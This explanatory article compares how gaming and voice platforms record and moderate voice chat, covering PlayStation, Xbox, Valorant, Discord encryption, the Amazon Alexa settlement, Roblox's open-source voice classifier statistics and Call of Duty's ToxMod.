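Clubhouse kept a recording only if somebody complained before the room closed, and X keeps every Space for a limited time. PlayStation and Xbox let players save a short clip and attach it to a report. Riot Games records every conversation in its shooter Valorant and deletes most of the audio after a day. Discord has encrypted its calls so that it can't hear them. In 2023 the US government sued Amazon for indefinitely keeping recordings of what children said to its voice assistant, Alexa.

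### Clips that players choose

When Sony launched the PlayStation 5 in November 2020, it let players attach part of a voice chat to a harassment report. Jensen (2020), writing for Sony in *Details on new voice chat functionality coming to PS5*, explained that the player selects up to 20 seconds from the last five minutes, and the console adds ten seconds before and ten after. Sony staff then listen to the clip. The extra seconds give them a little context that the player did not choose, though they would still miss a provocation a minute earlier.

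Jensen promised that the feature would never monitor or listen in on conversations. According to PlayStation's current instructions, the feature also doesn't actively record them. But a console can offer a player the past five minutes of conversation only if that audio has already been stored somewhere. The instructions make sense if "record" means keeping a copy that Sony can hear.

Players had first learned of the feature from a notice in a PlayStation 4 update, and Jensen apologized for not explaining it sooner. Under her post, several people argued that a private party among friends should stay private. One imagined a player who swears at a game, is suspended for a week and never finds out which friend reported him. Others pointed out that anyone can mute a speaker or leave. Many commenters were angrier about unrelated changes to the party system, so the thread is a poor guide to what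 players in general thought of the recordings.

Sony did not let anyone opt out, because it wanted all players to feel safe, not only those who switched the feature on. An opt-out would also have let harassers keep their voices out of the evidence. Muting is a weaker remedy than the commenters supposed, because it protects only the person who mutes, and the speaker can still abuse others.

Only PlayStation 5 owners can submit a voice clip, though it can include PlayStation 4 owners who talk to them. A player who doesn't know who was talking can select "I'm Unsure", which leaves Sony's moderators to identify the speaker. Sony may suspend players who file false reports.

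In July 2023, Microsoft began testing voice reports on Xbox with volunteers in six English-language markets (Xbox, 2023). The player saves the last 60 seconds of the game as video, and the clip stays on the console for 24 "online hours". If the player doesn't submit it, the console sends a reminder and eventually erases it. Players can't edit, download or share the clip, which makes it harder to doctor the evidence or post it to humiliate the speaker. The Xbox Safety Team reviews what players submit and tells them whether it took action.

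Xbox lets players save a clip first and decide later whether to report it, so someone who is upset or in the middle of a match can press a button and think about it afterward. But they have to save it quickly, because the clip covers only the last 60 seconds. If a player freezes for two minutes after hearing a slur, it is too late to capture it on Xbox, but not on PlayStation, which keeps the last five minutes.

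### A day of everyone's speech in Valorant

Riot Games records Valorant voice chat itself, so players don't have to save anything. Riot first told players that it would not actively monitor live conversations and would review recordings only after someone reported disruptive behavior. In July 2022 it began recording English speech in North America to train its language models, but did not yet use the results to judge reports. It began a trial of the moderation system in February 2023.

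Riot Games now also acts on abuse that no one reports. Its current support page describes systems that detect abusive language in text and speech and automatically restrict the offender's chat. The first restriction may last a day, and repeated offences can lead to a ban from the game. This shows how a company can find new uses for recordings after telling people it would use them narrowly.

Riot keeps all audio for at least 24 hours, and a report extends that to seven days. If Riot imposes a penalty, it keeps the audio for a period tied to the length of the penalty, up to two years in most regions, according to Riot Games' *VALORANT Voice Evaluation Update*. Unlike a suspended Clubhouse user, a player who appeals during a ban can therefore expect the company to still have the recording.

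Transcripts follow different rules. Riot creates one only after a report, or after its software detects a violation and Riot issues a penalty. It keeps the transcript of a reported conversation for two years, or seven in Brazil, even if it deletes the audio after a week. This is odd when Riot clears the player, because it keeps the words but deletes the audio, which may have shown from the player's tone that they were a joke. Riot has published different retention periods for audio in Brazil after a penalty, with up to seven years in its announcement and two years on its support page.

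In some regions, players see a notice that lets them refuse recording. Those who refuse lose voice chat.

| | What a reviewer receives | Who can start a report | Time limit | Who reviews it | Kept after a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation | Up to 40 seconds of sound | A player on a PlayStation 5 | The words must be in the last five minutes of talk | Sony's moderators | Not stated |
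| Xbox | 60 seconds of video | A player on an Xbox One or Series X or S | 60 seconds to save, then 24 online hours to submit | Xbox Safety Team | Not stated |
| Valorant | Riot's own recording | A player or Riot's software | 24 hours | Riot, partly by software | Seven days, or up to two years after a penalty |

The listener in the Clubhouse example heard a slur at 8:40 and complained at 10:00. In Valorant, the recording would still exist. On Xbox, it would exist if the listener had saved it by 8:41. On PlayStation, it would be gone if the conversation had continued in the meantime.

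### How Discord stopped being able to listen

Before Discord encrypted its calls, it could have listened to them but chose not to. It told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that running detection models on so much audio would be "prohibitively expensive" and would take resources from its other safety work (*BOSE Non-periodic Notices Summary*, 2024).

Ordinary encryption protects a call on its way to the company's server, where the company can decrypt it. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices in the call have the keys to decrypt it. Discord's *Meet DAVE* describes the end-to-end system the company introduced in September 2024. The speaker's device encrypts each short piece of sound before sending it. Discord's server passes the piece on without being able to decrypt it, and each listener's device then decrypts it.

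Every speaker has a separate key, which the other participants' devices also hold. Whenever someone joins or leaves, the devices switch to new keys, so a newcomer can't decrypt what people said earlier. Participants can also compare a string of numbers through another app to check that nobody is impersonating one of them.

According to Discord's technical description, the people the protocol is meant to keep out include the company's own employees and anyone who could compel them to hand over access. Discord can still learn that a call took place, who was in it and how long it lasted, but not what was said.

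According to Discord, end-to-end encryption became standard for every call at the start of March 2026, except in stage channels, which broadcast to larger audiences. Users can't turn it off. During the changeover, one participant with an unsupported app removed encryption for the whole call. Discord set 2 March 2026 as the date from which such apps could no longer connect. It has no current plans to encrypt text messages in this way.

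The American digital rights group EFF welcomed the change. It also noted that Discord differs from most encrypted chat apps because it hosts large public channels as well as private conversations. Encryption is less useful in a public voice channel that any stranger can join, because it mainly stops the company from listening.

### Reporting an encrypted call

Encryption doesn't prevent a participant from giving evidence to Discord, because the participant's device has already decrypted the sound. But Discord lacks a way for participants to send it. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3* found no reporting tool inside Discord's voice calls, video calls or live streams in the second half of 2025. eSafety's *Snapshot of the first regular report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2025) notes that the regulator had already criticized the lack of reporting for Discord's audio and livestreams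 in 2022 and 2023. Discord had not yet introduced call encryption in those years, so encryption can't be the original reason the reporting tools were missing.

Discord's reporting instructions cover messages and user profiles. Someone who hears abuse in a call can report the speaker's profile or go to the server's volunteer moderators, but can't attach what was said. Discord aims to review the most serious reports within 24 to 48 hours and harassment reports within a week. A European user who reports a message under the EU's Digital Services Act has to link to it, which isn't possible for speech in a call.

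On Discord, each listener's device could keep the short recording that Wang and colleagues suggested. The company says it designed its encryption to work with additional safety features. Proving who spoke would be difficult, though. Every participant's device holds every speaker's key, so a dishonest participant with enough technical skill could fake audio and encrypt it as if it came from somebody else. Fortnite's digital signatures address this problem. Discord's devices already create signing keys to identify participants, so something similar looks feasible. Speakers would lose some privacy, because a signed recording is much harder to disown if it leaks.

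Detection can also run on the user's own device. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2* describes how Apple's software checks images for nudity there and blurs them before the user looks, without interfering with encryption. A small audio classifier could likewise warn a listener without sending the conversation to anyone. Screening speech before the listener hears it would be harder than blurring an image, because holding speech back to check it interrupts the conversation.

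Encryption also makes it harder to protect children. eSafety cites an analysis by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects American reports of child sexual exploitation. The analysis links wider encryption to a fall in the number of reports. Encryption makes abuse harder for companies to find, so the fall doesn't mean there was less of it. Such concerns still influence the regulator's advice. In March 2026, as Discord finished encrypting its calls, Meta announced it would remove end-to-end encryption from Instagram's private messages.

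Companies don't always check calls that lack end-to-end encryption. Microsoft does not encrypt Teams calls end to end by default, yet eSafety found that Microsoft used no tools to detect live child abuse in them in the first half of 2025. By the second half of the year, Microsoft was the only one of seven companies using such tools in video calls.

Companies can also look for warning signs outside the call. Discord looked for communities engaged in sexual extortion (threatening to share intimate images unless the victim complies) by using a model that examined how servers were organized. eSafety points out that this would miss an offender who acts alone, such as a former partner. Discord had also tried software that looked for extortion in the language of direct messages, which it can read, but dropped it because the results were not accurate enough.

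### What Amazon kept

When Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, detects its name or another wake word, it saves the request as a recording and a transcript. The US government sued Amazon on 31 May 2023, in a case that began with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon kept recordings and transcripts forever by default, for both adults and children.

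More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, which included their names, birth dates and genders. Thousands of them had stopped using Alexa, but Amazon still had their data. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) lets a company keep a child's personal information only as long as is reasonably necessary to fulfill the purpose for which it was collected.

Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's speech: to answer their requests, to let parents review old recordings, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request requires storing the speech for a few seconds. It accepted that parents might want to listen later and that Amazon might want to improve its product, but argued that neither required keeping recordings forever. The complaint did not propose a retention period.

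Until mid-2019, when a parent or other user deleted an Alexa recording, Amazon kept the transcript and continued using it to improve its products. The transcript and play button disappeared from the user's screen, so the user had no reason to suspect that Amazon still had a copy.

Amazon also kept location data from the Alexa app that users had asked it to delete. It discovered the problem in February 2018 and marked it as fixed that October, but found in April 2019 that the fix had not worked. It continued to discover further deletion errors until early 2022. In both cases, users could not have checked whether Amazon had kept its promise.

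The complaint also alleges that 30,000 Amazon employees could access users' voice recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of them had no business need to. Amazon's policy prohibited giving employees more access than their jobs required.

In July 2023 a federal court entered a settlement that required Amazon to pay a $25 million penalty, roughly 35 minutes of revenue for a company with annual revenue of more than $380 billion. The US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* lists the changes the order required. Amazon had to delete child profiles that nobody had used for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep them. It also had to delete voice and location data on request and explain its retention practices to users.

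The FTC adds that Amazon may not create or improve products with data that a customer has told it to delete. This closes the gap revealed by the leftover transcripts. But as the two agencies describe it, the order sets no general time limit on keeping recordings in active profiles.

Amazon disagreed with the FTC's claims, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine*. The company settled, so no court decided whether they were true. The case also does not establish how long a company may keep a child's speech to investigate harm, because that was not one of Amazon's reasons for keeping it. Under COPPA, a company that kept recordings for that purpose would still have to show that it needed them for as long as it kept them.

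### Conversations with an AI

Discord could encrypt its calls so that it couldn't listen to them, because it only carried them from one person to another. An operator that runs spoken AI on its own servers needs access to the user's speech to produce an answer, so the user's privacy depends on what the operator does with the speech afterwards.

Some operators leave much of the decision about how long to keep recordings to the user. Under the terms OpenAI published in 2025 for ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which predate GPT-Live, it stored a conversation's audio alongside the transcript for as long as the user kept the chat. If the user deleted the chat, OpenAI deleted the audio within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. Since September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information from it, Amazon has let Alexa users choose automatic deletion after three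 or 18 months. At the time of the lawsuit, the default was still to keep everything.

Default settings matter because many people never change them. If the default is to keep a conversation, someone who becomes worried about it weeks later can usually go back to it. But a person who confides in an AI may also leave a recording for anyone who later gets into the account.

Section 55 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 excludes "one-to-one live aural communications" from the user content that the Act regulates. As passed, the exemption covers real-time sound between two users, much like a telephone call. It doesn't cover calls that include other content, such as video, or a voice channel with three people in it.

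The exemption probably does not cover a conversation between a person and ChatGPT, because there is only one user. The Act can treat a bot as a user, but not if the service's provider controls it, as OpenAI controls ChatGPT. The Act's rules on user content don't apply to the conversation either, because they cover only content that another user of the service may encounter.

A talking bot that an outside developer adds to a chat platform is a harder case. Because the platform's owner does not control the bot, it might count as a user if its functions include interacting with what other users post or say. A private spoken conversation with it could then be exempt, like a telephone call between two people. Parliament wrote the exemption for calls between people, and its wording fits bots awkwardly.

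### How long is long enough

The best argument for keeping recordings of speech is that people need time to act on them. A listener may take a day to report, a reviewer may take a week, and a penalized player may need another two weeks to appeal. On those assumptions, a platform has to keep reported audio for 22 days but unreported audio for only one. A single retention period would either delete evidence too early or store a lot of harmless conversation for no reason.

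Where the audio is stored makes an even bigger difference. Suppose people on a platform talk for a million hours a day and file 1,000 reports. If the company keeps everything for 24 hours, it holds about a million hours of speech at any time. If players' devices store the speech instead, and each report uploads five minutes that the company keeps for a week, it holds about 583 hours. That leaves far less audio to leak, for employees to misuse or for a government to demand.

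The smaller archive is useful only when somebody reports, so it can't help when the victim doesn't recognize the harm. The company also can't search its own servers for violations. The archive would be a poor way to detect grooming, in which an adult gradually gains a child's trust, because a 40-second clip from any one evening might contain only friendly talk. Evidence of grooming may require weeks of recorded conversation, the kind of record that would most damage a child's privacy if it leaked.

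A company can reduce the risks of a larger archive by limiting who may listen to it and what they may use it for. Riot's early assurances and Amazon's access policy both set such limits. But Riot later added automatic detection, and Amazon, according to the complaint, broke its own policy for about a year. Deletion is more dependable, as long as the company deletes every copy, because it doesn't require future managers to keep a promise.

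On Discord or PlayStation, a missing recording usually leaves one user's word against another's, and the company has little reason to prefer either. But if a spoken AI gives a child dangerous advice, the operator's recording may be the only evidence against the operator. A rule that lets the operator delete it quickly protects the operator's reputation as well as the child's privacy. Giving the user, or a child's parent, a copy that the operator can't erase would let the operator delete its own recording without destroying the evidence, though it would also give a controlling parent a record of everything the child had confided.

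## Roblox's automatic voice classifier

Unlike Discord, which can no longer listen to its users' calls, Roblox can listen to voice chat, and it runs software that checks for rule-breaking speech while players are still talking. A second model then selects a warning or a penalty. Roblox has released three versions of its detector for anyone to download, with test results for each, so outsiders can check some of the company's claims about it.

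### Labels from transcripts

A classifier learns from examples, in this case clips of speech with labels such as "profanity" or "no violation". Roblox had almost none when it started. It estimated that it needed thousands of hours of labelled speech in each language, which would take people years to label. They would also have had to listen to a great deal of abuse, which Liu and colleagues give as another reason for automating the labelling.

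Roblox cut its recordings at silences, transcribed the pieces and used its text filter to label the transcripts. The filter combines a language model with fixed rules for particular word patterns. Roblox then paired each label with the original audio and trained a new model to predict the label from the audio alone.

Suppose a player says, "Nobody wants you here, just quit." The filter labels the transcript as bullying. The new model receives only the recording and that label. After training on many thousands of such pairs, it can score recordings outside its training data without transcribing them.

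Roblox decided against transcribing all live chat because it would be slow and expensive, and it reports that its compact model is just as accurate. This is a modest claim, because the model learned from the transcripts' labels and probably picked up some of their mistakes. Roblox tested the model against labels from its own moderators, who were already listening to clips that players had reported.

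Roblox's legal disclosures describe a different system. Its *2024 Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, which EU law requires, states that Roblox transcribes voice chat and classifies the text. Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) repeats this but also links to the classifier that works without a transcript. The disclosures may confuse the labelling process with the live system, or Roblox may use both methods for different jobs. A player appealing a penalty would want to know which method was used, because a transcript can contain a word the player never said.

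The two methods may differ less in practice than they do on paper. Liu and colleagues trained an audio classifier towards two goals at once. One was to predict the right label. The other was to make the model's internal summary of each clip resemble the summary that a text model produced from the transcript. They combined the two errors in one formula:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{classifier}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{text}}$$

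Training reduces *L*, and α sets how much each goal counts. The researchers got the best results with α at 0.1, the lowest value they tried, which put nine-tenths of the weight on matching the text. On the same scale as the earlier scores, the score for racism rose from 66 to 77 and the score for bullying from 37 to 41. The researchers concluded that detecting toxic speech depends mostly on understanding what the speaker means.

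The second goal further reduces the model's incentive to use tone of voice, which the transcripts already leave out. Since the second version, Roblox has finished the training with clips that people labelled by ear. Those labels can go out of date when the company changes its rules. Roblox still trains on the old clips, but gives the model a separate output for the old policy, so that they improve how it processes speech in general without affecting its current decisions.

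### A small model trained by a large one

In 2024, Roblox compared three models. The first was WavLM, an existing speech model that Roblox adapted using its machine-labelled clips. It classified speech well but ran too slowly for live use. The second, which Roblox trained from scratch, had a similar design with fewer layers.

Roblox made the third by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the scores of a larger "teacher". The student can learn more from each clip this way than from a label alone. For a clip labeled "bullying", a teacher might give scores of 0.7 for bullying and 0.2 for profanity, which also indicate how uncertain the case is and what else it resembles. Roblox's teacher used part of Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI.

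| Model | Training speech | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | Computation per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted WavLM | 2,300 hours | 96 million | 102 milliseconds |
| Trained from scratch | 7,071 hours | 52 million | 83 milliseconds |
| Distilled | 4,080 hours | 48 million | 50 milliseconds |

The distilled model was about as accurate as the first, but half the size and twice as fast. Roblox made it even more efficient by storing some of the model's numbers less precisely. It also added a filter that discards silence and background noise, which reduced the audio to classify by about 10 percent and helped with noisy microphones.

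The model Roblox released to the public that year seems to have been the slow one. Roblox's documentation describes an adapted WavLM trained on 2,374 hours of speech, which closely matches the first row. Published accuracy figures for the first version therefore probably don't describe what players encountered.

### Most of the delay is waiting

The distilled model, the fastest of the three, needs 0.75 seconds to process a full 15-second clip. Someone who starts a 15-second rant with a slur could therefore go almost 16 seconds without a warning, and about 95 percent of that delay would come from waiting for the rant to finish. The slowest model would need 1.53 seconds for the same clip, so using the fastest one saves less than a second.

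Shorter remarks can get a faster response. If the software checks a four-second insult as soon as the speaker pauses, it needs only 0.2 seconds of computation. Roblox doesn't explain exactly when it sends a clip for checking, but in 2025 it wrote that the classifier moderated voice chat "within 15 seconds".

Either way, the listener has already heard the insult, and a faster computer wouldn't change this, so the warning can affect only what the speaker says next.

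Speed matters more for cost. At its busiest in 2024, the system handled more than 2,000 clips a second. If every clip lasted 15 seconds, keeping up would take about 1,500 copies of the distilled model running constantly, or more than 3,000 of the slowest model. Roblox says the peak had reached 10,000 clips a second by June 2026.

Even 15 seconds can be too little context. When Liu and colleagues tested longer recordings, they split them into 15-second pieces and took the highest score. This works for a slur, which normally fits in one piece, but someone who belittles another player for ten minutes without saying anything terrible in any 15 seconds could get a low score throughout. Roblox's *Inside the Tech*, an interview with the engineering manager Andrew Portner, says the company looks at patterns over time before it acts, but doesn't explain how.

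### Three versions, thirty languages

| | Version 1 (2024) | Version 2 (2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Training speech | 2,374 hours | Over 100,000 hours | About 279,000 hours |
| English recall at a 1% false positive rate | 30.9% | 59.1% | 67.9% |

The first version looked much better when Roblox released it, with an average precision of about 94 out of 100 on a test of 9,795 clips. But only 43 percent of those clips were harmless, whereas most speech in a real game is. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model*, which announced the second version, reported that the first version's recall was 30.9 percent when it wrongly flagged one harmless clip in 100, meaning it missed more than two-thirds of violations.

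The second version nearly doubled English recall, to 59.1 percent according to the announcement or 58.2 percent according to the model's documentation. For this version, Roblox used far more speech, included extra examples of abuse, and added the human-labelled clips. It doesn't report how much each change contributed.

The third version, released in June 2026, also looks for disruptive noise and requests for personal information. The noise category would cover some of the screaming that Discord's volunteers had to deal with one person at a time. But Roblox left noise out of its published tests, so there is no figure for how well the software detects it.

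Recall varies widely by language. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the third version catches 67.9 percent of violations in English, 75.2 percent in Polish and 69.6 percent in Thai, but only 30.2 percent in Arabic, 29.7 percent in Greek and 29.5 percent in Czech. Roblox's overall figure of 61 percent is weighted toward the languages its players speak most, so it is a poor estimate of recall for Arabic or Greek speakers.

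Roblox set the classifier's false positive rate at 1 percent for every language, so Arabic and English speakers who follow the rules face the same risk of being wrongly flagged. But the classifier misses seven in ten violations in Arabic, compared with about three in ten in English, so Arabic speakers get less than half the protection.

The low scores could reflect weaker speech recognition or text filtering in those languages, since the automatic labels depend on both. Roblox may also have less speech to train on in some languages. It hasn't published the hours of speech for each language in the third version, but in the earlier research by Liu and colleagues, the hours ranged from 4,080 for English to 615 for German. Larger languages don't reliably score higher, though. Recall in Russian is only 37.7 percent, half the figure for Polish.

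Roblox's difficulties with Arabic go beyond voice. Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reported that the company had switched off chat altogether in the United Arab Emirates. This protects players from abuse the software would miss, but stops them from talking to each other. Roblox could instead leave voice chat on and rely more on reports and Arabic-speaking human reviewers, which would cost more per player.

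### A million clips of ordinary speech

Roblox's published precision for English is 68.5 percent, so about two in three flags in its test were correct.

If only one clip in 1,000 broke the rules, precision would fall to about 6 percent, because a million clips would produce 679 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms.

The published figures also make it possible to work out how common violations were in Roblox's test. With recall *r*, precision *p*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

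$$\frac{b}{1-b} = \frac{f\,p}{r\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.685}{0.679 \times 0.315} \approx 0.032$$

This gives a base rate of about 3 percent, roughly 30 times the rate in the example. The table shows both calculations for other languages. The last two columns are calculated from Roblox's figures.

| Language | Recall | Published precision | Violations in the test set | Precision if 0.1% of clips break the rules |
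|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% | About 20% | 7% |
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% | About 3% | 6% |
| Japanese | 49.5% | 58.3% | About 3% | 5% |
| Arabic | 30.2% | 79.5% | About 11% | 3% |
| Greek | 29.7% | 67.3% | About 6% | 3% |

If violations were equally rare in both languages, a flag in Arabic would be about half as likely to be correct as one in English. The published precision is higher for Arabic because the Arabic test contained more violations.

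The same calculation helps explain a discrepancy in Roblox's results. The company reports that the third version's recall was 14 percent higher than the second's across the eight languages the second covered, weighted by how much people speak each one. But in the published results for each language, recall rose only in English and fell in the other seven, for example from 74.1 to 67.4 percent in German. The calculation suggests that violations made up about 9 percent of the older Portuguese test set and 3 percent of the newer one. Roblox evidently changed the test, and the new clips may have been harder. It probably got the 14 percent figure by running both versions on the new clips, but it hasn't published those results by language.

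The figure of one violation in 1,000 clips is only an illustration, as no one outside Roblox knows the real rate. Roblox described the test sets for its second version as resembling its voice chat traffic, and the English one also contained about 3 percent violations. If that is the true rate, about two-thirds of flags would be correct. If the rate is 1 percent, 41 percent of flags would be. Either rate is possible because Roblox counts profanity as a violation, and children and teenagers swear often.

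The 1 percent false positive rate is also a standard for comparing models. Roblox's live system uses different models and stricter settings, which it would need at its scale. Roblox's 1.1 million hours of voice chat a day would make 264 million 15-second clips, and at a 1 percent rate the software would wrongly flag more than two million of them every day. Roblox's *Q1-Q2 2024 California AB 587 Transparency Report* counts about 1.5 million actions over voice chat in a quarter. That total covers only harassment, hate speech and extremism, and comes from a year when Roblox was smaller, but the difference is still very large.

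A stricter setting can make most flags correct, but it also misses more violations. Suppose it lowers the false positive rate to one in 10,000 and recall to 30 percent. A million clips with 1,000 violations would then produce 300 correct flags and about 100 false ones. Three in four flags would be right, but the software would miss 700 violations.

Waiting for several flags before punishing anyone also reduces mistakes, but less than it might seem to. A player who talks continuously for an hour without breaking any rules produces 240 clips and, at a 1 percent false positive rate, would get two or three false flags. Errors may also cluster. If a player's accent causes one false flag, it will probably cause more, so a second flag isn't independent confirmation of the first.

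The classifier's flags are more likely to be correct when a player has already reported the speech. If a third of reported clips break the rules, about 97 percent of its flags in English would be correct even at a 1 percent false positive rate. This may explain why Roblox was willing to use it to decide reports. According to Portner, within months of the launch it was handling almost all reports of abuse in English voice chat.

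### Did the warnings work?

After Roblox began sending automatic warnings, reports of severe voice abuse fell by 15.3 percent and violations per minute of speech fell by 11.4 percent. This is a useful reduction for an intervention that only briefly embarrasses the speaker, but it leaves most of the abuse in place.

Roblox calls these early trials experiments, but it doesn't report how many players took part, how long the trials lasted, or the margin of error. It also doesn't say whether it compared players who could receive warnings with similar players who couldn't. Without that comparison, a school holiday or a popular new game could have caused some of the change.

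The two measures have different weaknesses. Only software could count violations in every minute of speech, so the 11.4 percent figure presumably comes from the classifier. If players learned which words it flags and switched to others, the count would fall even if they were just as abusive. Reports come from people, who would still notice the new insults, but many targets never report anything. Because both measures fell, a real improvement is more likely.

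Roblox later tried warnings and short time-outs in written chat, which reduced filtered messages by 5 percent and penalties following abuse reports by 6 percent. The effect may have been larger in voice chat because players who swore aloud had often received no feedback from Roblox before, whereas written chat already had a filter that gave immediate feedback by hiding offending words.

Roblox's most impressive figure is a drop of more than 50 percent in abuse reports per hour of speech among American users. In 2025 the company described this as the change since it released the first model, and in June 2026 it attributed the same drop to the initial launch and the warnings. The figure is therefore not evidence that the second or third version reduced abuse further.

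It is also hard to know how much of the fall the classifier caused. Roblox made more than 40 safety improvements in 2024, including an overhaul of its parental controls. Some abusive players lost access to voice chat, which is an effect of the system, but others may have moved to Discord, where their targets' complaints would not go to Roblox. New players may also have been less inclined to report abuse. People talking less would not explain the fall, because the figure is per hour of speech.

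Roblox has tested penalties more carefully. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) describes two field experiments on the platform. The first compared one-hour and one-day suspensions for 511,304 users who had broken a rule for the first time in a month. The second compared one-day and three-day suspensions for 262,745 users on their second violation. All three researchers had ties to Roblox, but they published the number of users, the design and the outcomes they measured.

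In both experiments, the longer suspension led to fewer repeat offences and fewer reports from other players. Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior* reports that in the first experiment the longer suspension reduced reoffending by 13 percent among first-time violators but only 4 percent among frequent ones. The effect lasted at least three weeks and then faded. Time spent on Roblox fell by no more than 2 percent, so the company had little commercial reason to avoid the longer suspension.

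These experiments covered harassment, bullying and scams of all kinds, so they don't show what a voice warning does. Roblox could use the same design to test the warnings. It could withhold them from a small group of players for a few weeks, then have human reviewers judge a sample of clips from both groups without knowing which group each speaker belonged to. Some players would hear more abuse during the trial, but the company would learn what the warnings do and whether they work better on first-time offenders, as the longer suspensions did.

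### Better than a human moderator?

Roblox has claimed since 2024 that its system detects violations in voice chat more accurately than human moderators. It also has a policy of using AI only where AI has much higher precision and recall than people working at the same scale. The posts making these claims don't include the human moderators' precision or recall, so readers can't compare them with the software's figures.

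Two Roblox employees gave a more qualified account at the 2025 Game Developers Conference, about a year after the system went into use. According to PC Gamer's *Humans still surpass machines*, Hannes Heikinheimo, who led voice safety, said software was more effective and consistent than people in very clear cases. He said people could still do better when a remark was borderline, or when a type of abuse was so rare that the software had few examples to learn from.

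Both accounts can be true because clear cases are common. Kiran Bhat, a senior technical director, told the same audience that a list of 50 keywords would capture the vast majority of offences. In a hypothetical set of 100 violations, 90 contain an obvious slur or swear word and ten are subtle. Software that catches 81 obvious violations and two subtle ones finds 83, while a tired moderator who catches 72 obvious ones and seven subtle ones finds 79. But the software misses eight of the ten subtle violations, which might include an adult slowly gaining a child's trust.

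"More accurate" is also hard to define when people disagree about the right answer. Roblox tests its policies by giving the same examples to several people, and considers a policy clear enough if their labels agree at least 80 percent of the time. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, several people labelled each clip to reduce individual mistakes. A classifier could count as more accurate than human moderators by matching the group's verdict more often than any one moderator does. It would still be reproducing human judgement, including any prejudice the group shared.

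Roblox still employs people to handle appeals, complex investigations and rare cases. In Call of Duty, human moderators review what the software flags. Roblox's approach lets it respond to far more speech, but it may penalize a player before anyone has listened to the clip.

Appeals give some evidence of how often the penalties are wrong. According to Roblox's *Q3 2023 California AB 587 Transparency Report*, users appealed 129,425 voice penalties in that quarter and won 19,398 times, or 15 percent. The success rate for written chat was 2.3 percent. The rate for voice had fallen to 4.1 percent by the first quarter of 2024 and was 3.1 percent in the second, compared with about 1.2 percent for written chat.

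The fall came around when Roblox introduced the classifier, and either better decisions or a stricter approach to appeals could explain it. The reports don't separate penalties the classifier imposed from those a person imposed. Even the "moderator review" category includes violations that software found.

These figures may leave out the players most likely to suffer from a false alarm. Roblox lets players appeal warnings, but few would bother to contest one that has already disappeared from the screen. Roblox's *Policies & Procedures Governing Content Moderation* also says that an appeal may not apply to a penalty that has already ended, such as a 20-minute time-out. A player who loses voice chat for the rest of a match because the software misheard a word may therefore be unable to appeal afterwards.

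## Call of Duty: machine flags and human review

On Roblox, software may penalize a player before anyone has listened to what the player said. By contrast, when Activision began testing ToxMod in its Call of Duty shooters, it promised that the software would report abuse and the company would decide what to do about it. According to Activision's *Call of Duty Takes Aim at Voice Chat Toxicity* (2023), the trial began on 30 August 2023 in North America, in English, in Modern Warfare II and Warzone. On 10 November, when Modern Warfare III came out, Activision extended the system to the rest of the world except the Asia-Pacific region.

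### From a remark to a score

"I'm going to kill you" is an ordinary thing to say in a shooter, so a filter for the word "kill" would flag nearly everyone. Kowert and Woodwell use this example in *Moderation challenges in digital gaming spaces* to explain why ToxMod also considers tone and context.

Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation*, a case study of its work with Activision, describes three stages. Triage selects conversations, which the software then analyzes more closely, considering slang, tone of voice and what the players say to each other. If a violation still looks very likely, the software escalates the case to Activision.

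In a submission to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, Modulate adds that the closer analysis can include whether anyone is laughing or crying, each player's past behavior, and whether a child is talking to an adult. The remark "I'm going to kill you" should score low if the target laughs and plays on, but high if the speaker adds that he knows where she lives.

ToxMod gives each flagged clip a category, such as violent speech or racial hate speech, and a severity score of up to 20. In 2022, according to Kowert and Woodwell, a score above 10 meant a clip was offensive, and moderators generally considered a score of 13 or more grounds for a ban. In Grand Theft Auto Online, which also uses ToxMod, only clips that score at least 15 count as violations. Activision doesn't give its threshold in its progress reports, although moving it by a point or two could change every percentage in them.

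Accounts differ on whether ToxMod uses transcripts. Olaizola Rosenblat says it analyzes sound directly instead of transcribing it, but Kowert and Woodwell list transcribed words among its inputs. Modulate's *Prosocial Voice in Call of Duty*, a study of friendly remarks in Warzone between December 2025 and February 2026, also relied on transcripts. The software probably transcribes only the conversations that triage selects, which would fit Pappas's statement that it doesn't transcribe every word. A transcription error could therefore still raise a player's score.

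ToxMod also uses listeners' reactions to judge slurs. PC Gamer's *Call of Duty enlists AI to eavesdrop on voice chat* quotes Modulate's explanation that the software scores a racial slur much higher if it clearly offends others than if friends use it among themselves. This is a sensible way to handle the cases that divided Discord's volunteers. But a player who has learned that objecting invites more abuse may say nothing, and the software could mistake that silence for indifference.

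### Who decides on a penalty

In a Q&A published on the first day of the trial, Activision said that the system "only submits reports about toxic behavior" and that the company decides how to respond. PC Gamer took this to mean that a person would, in theory, judge each case before any penalty. In *Call of Duty's new AI chat moderator can tell "hate speech" from "friendly banter"*, Rock Paper Shotgun also expected Activision staff to make the final decision, perhaps after reviewing a recording. But the Q&A did not strictly promise that a person would listen, because a company can also decide how to respond by writing rules for its software to apply.

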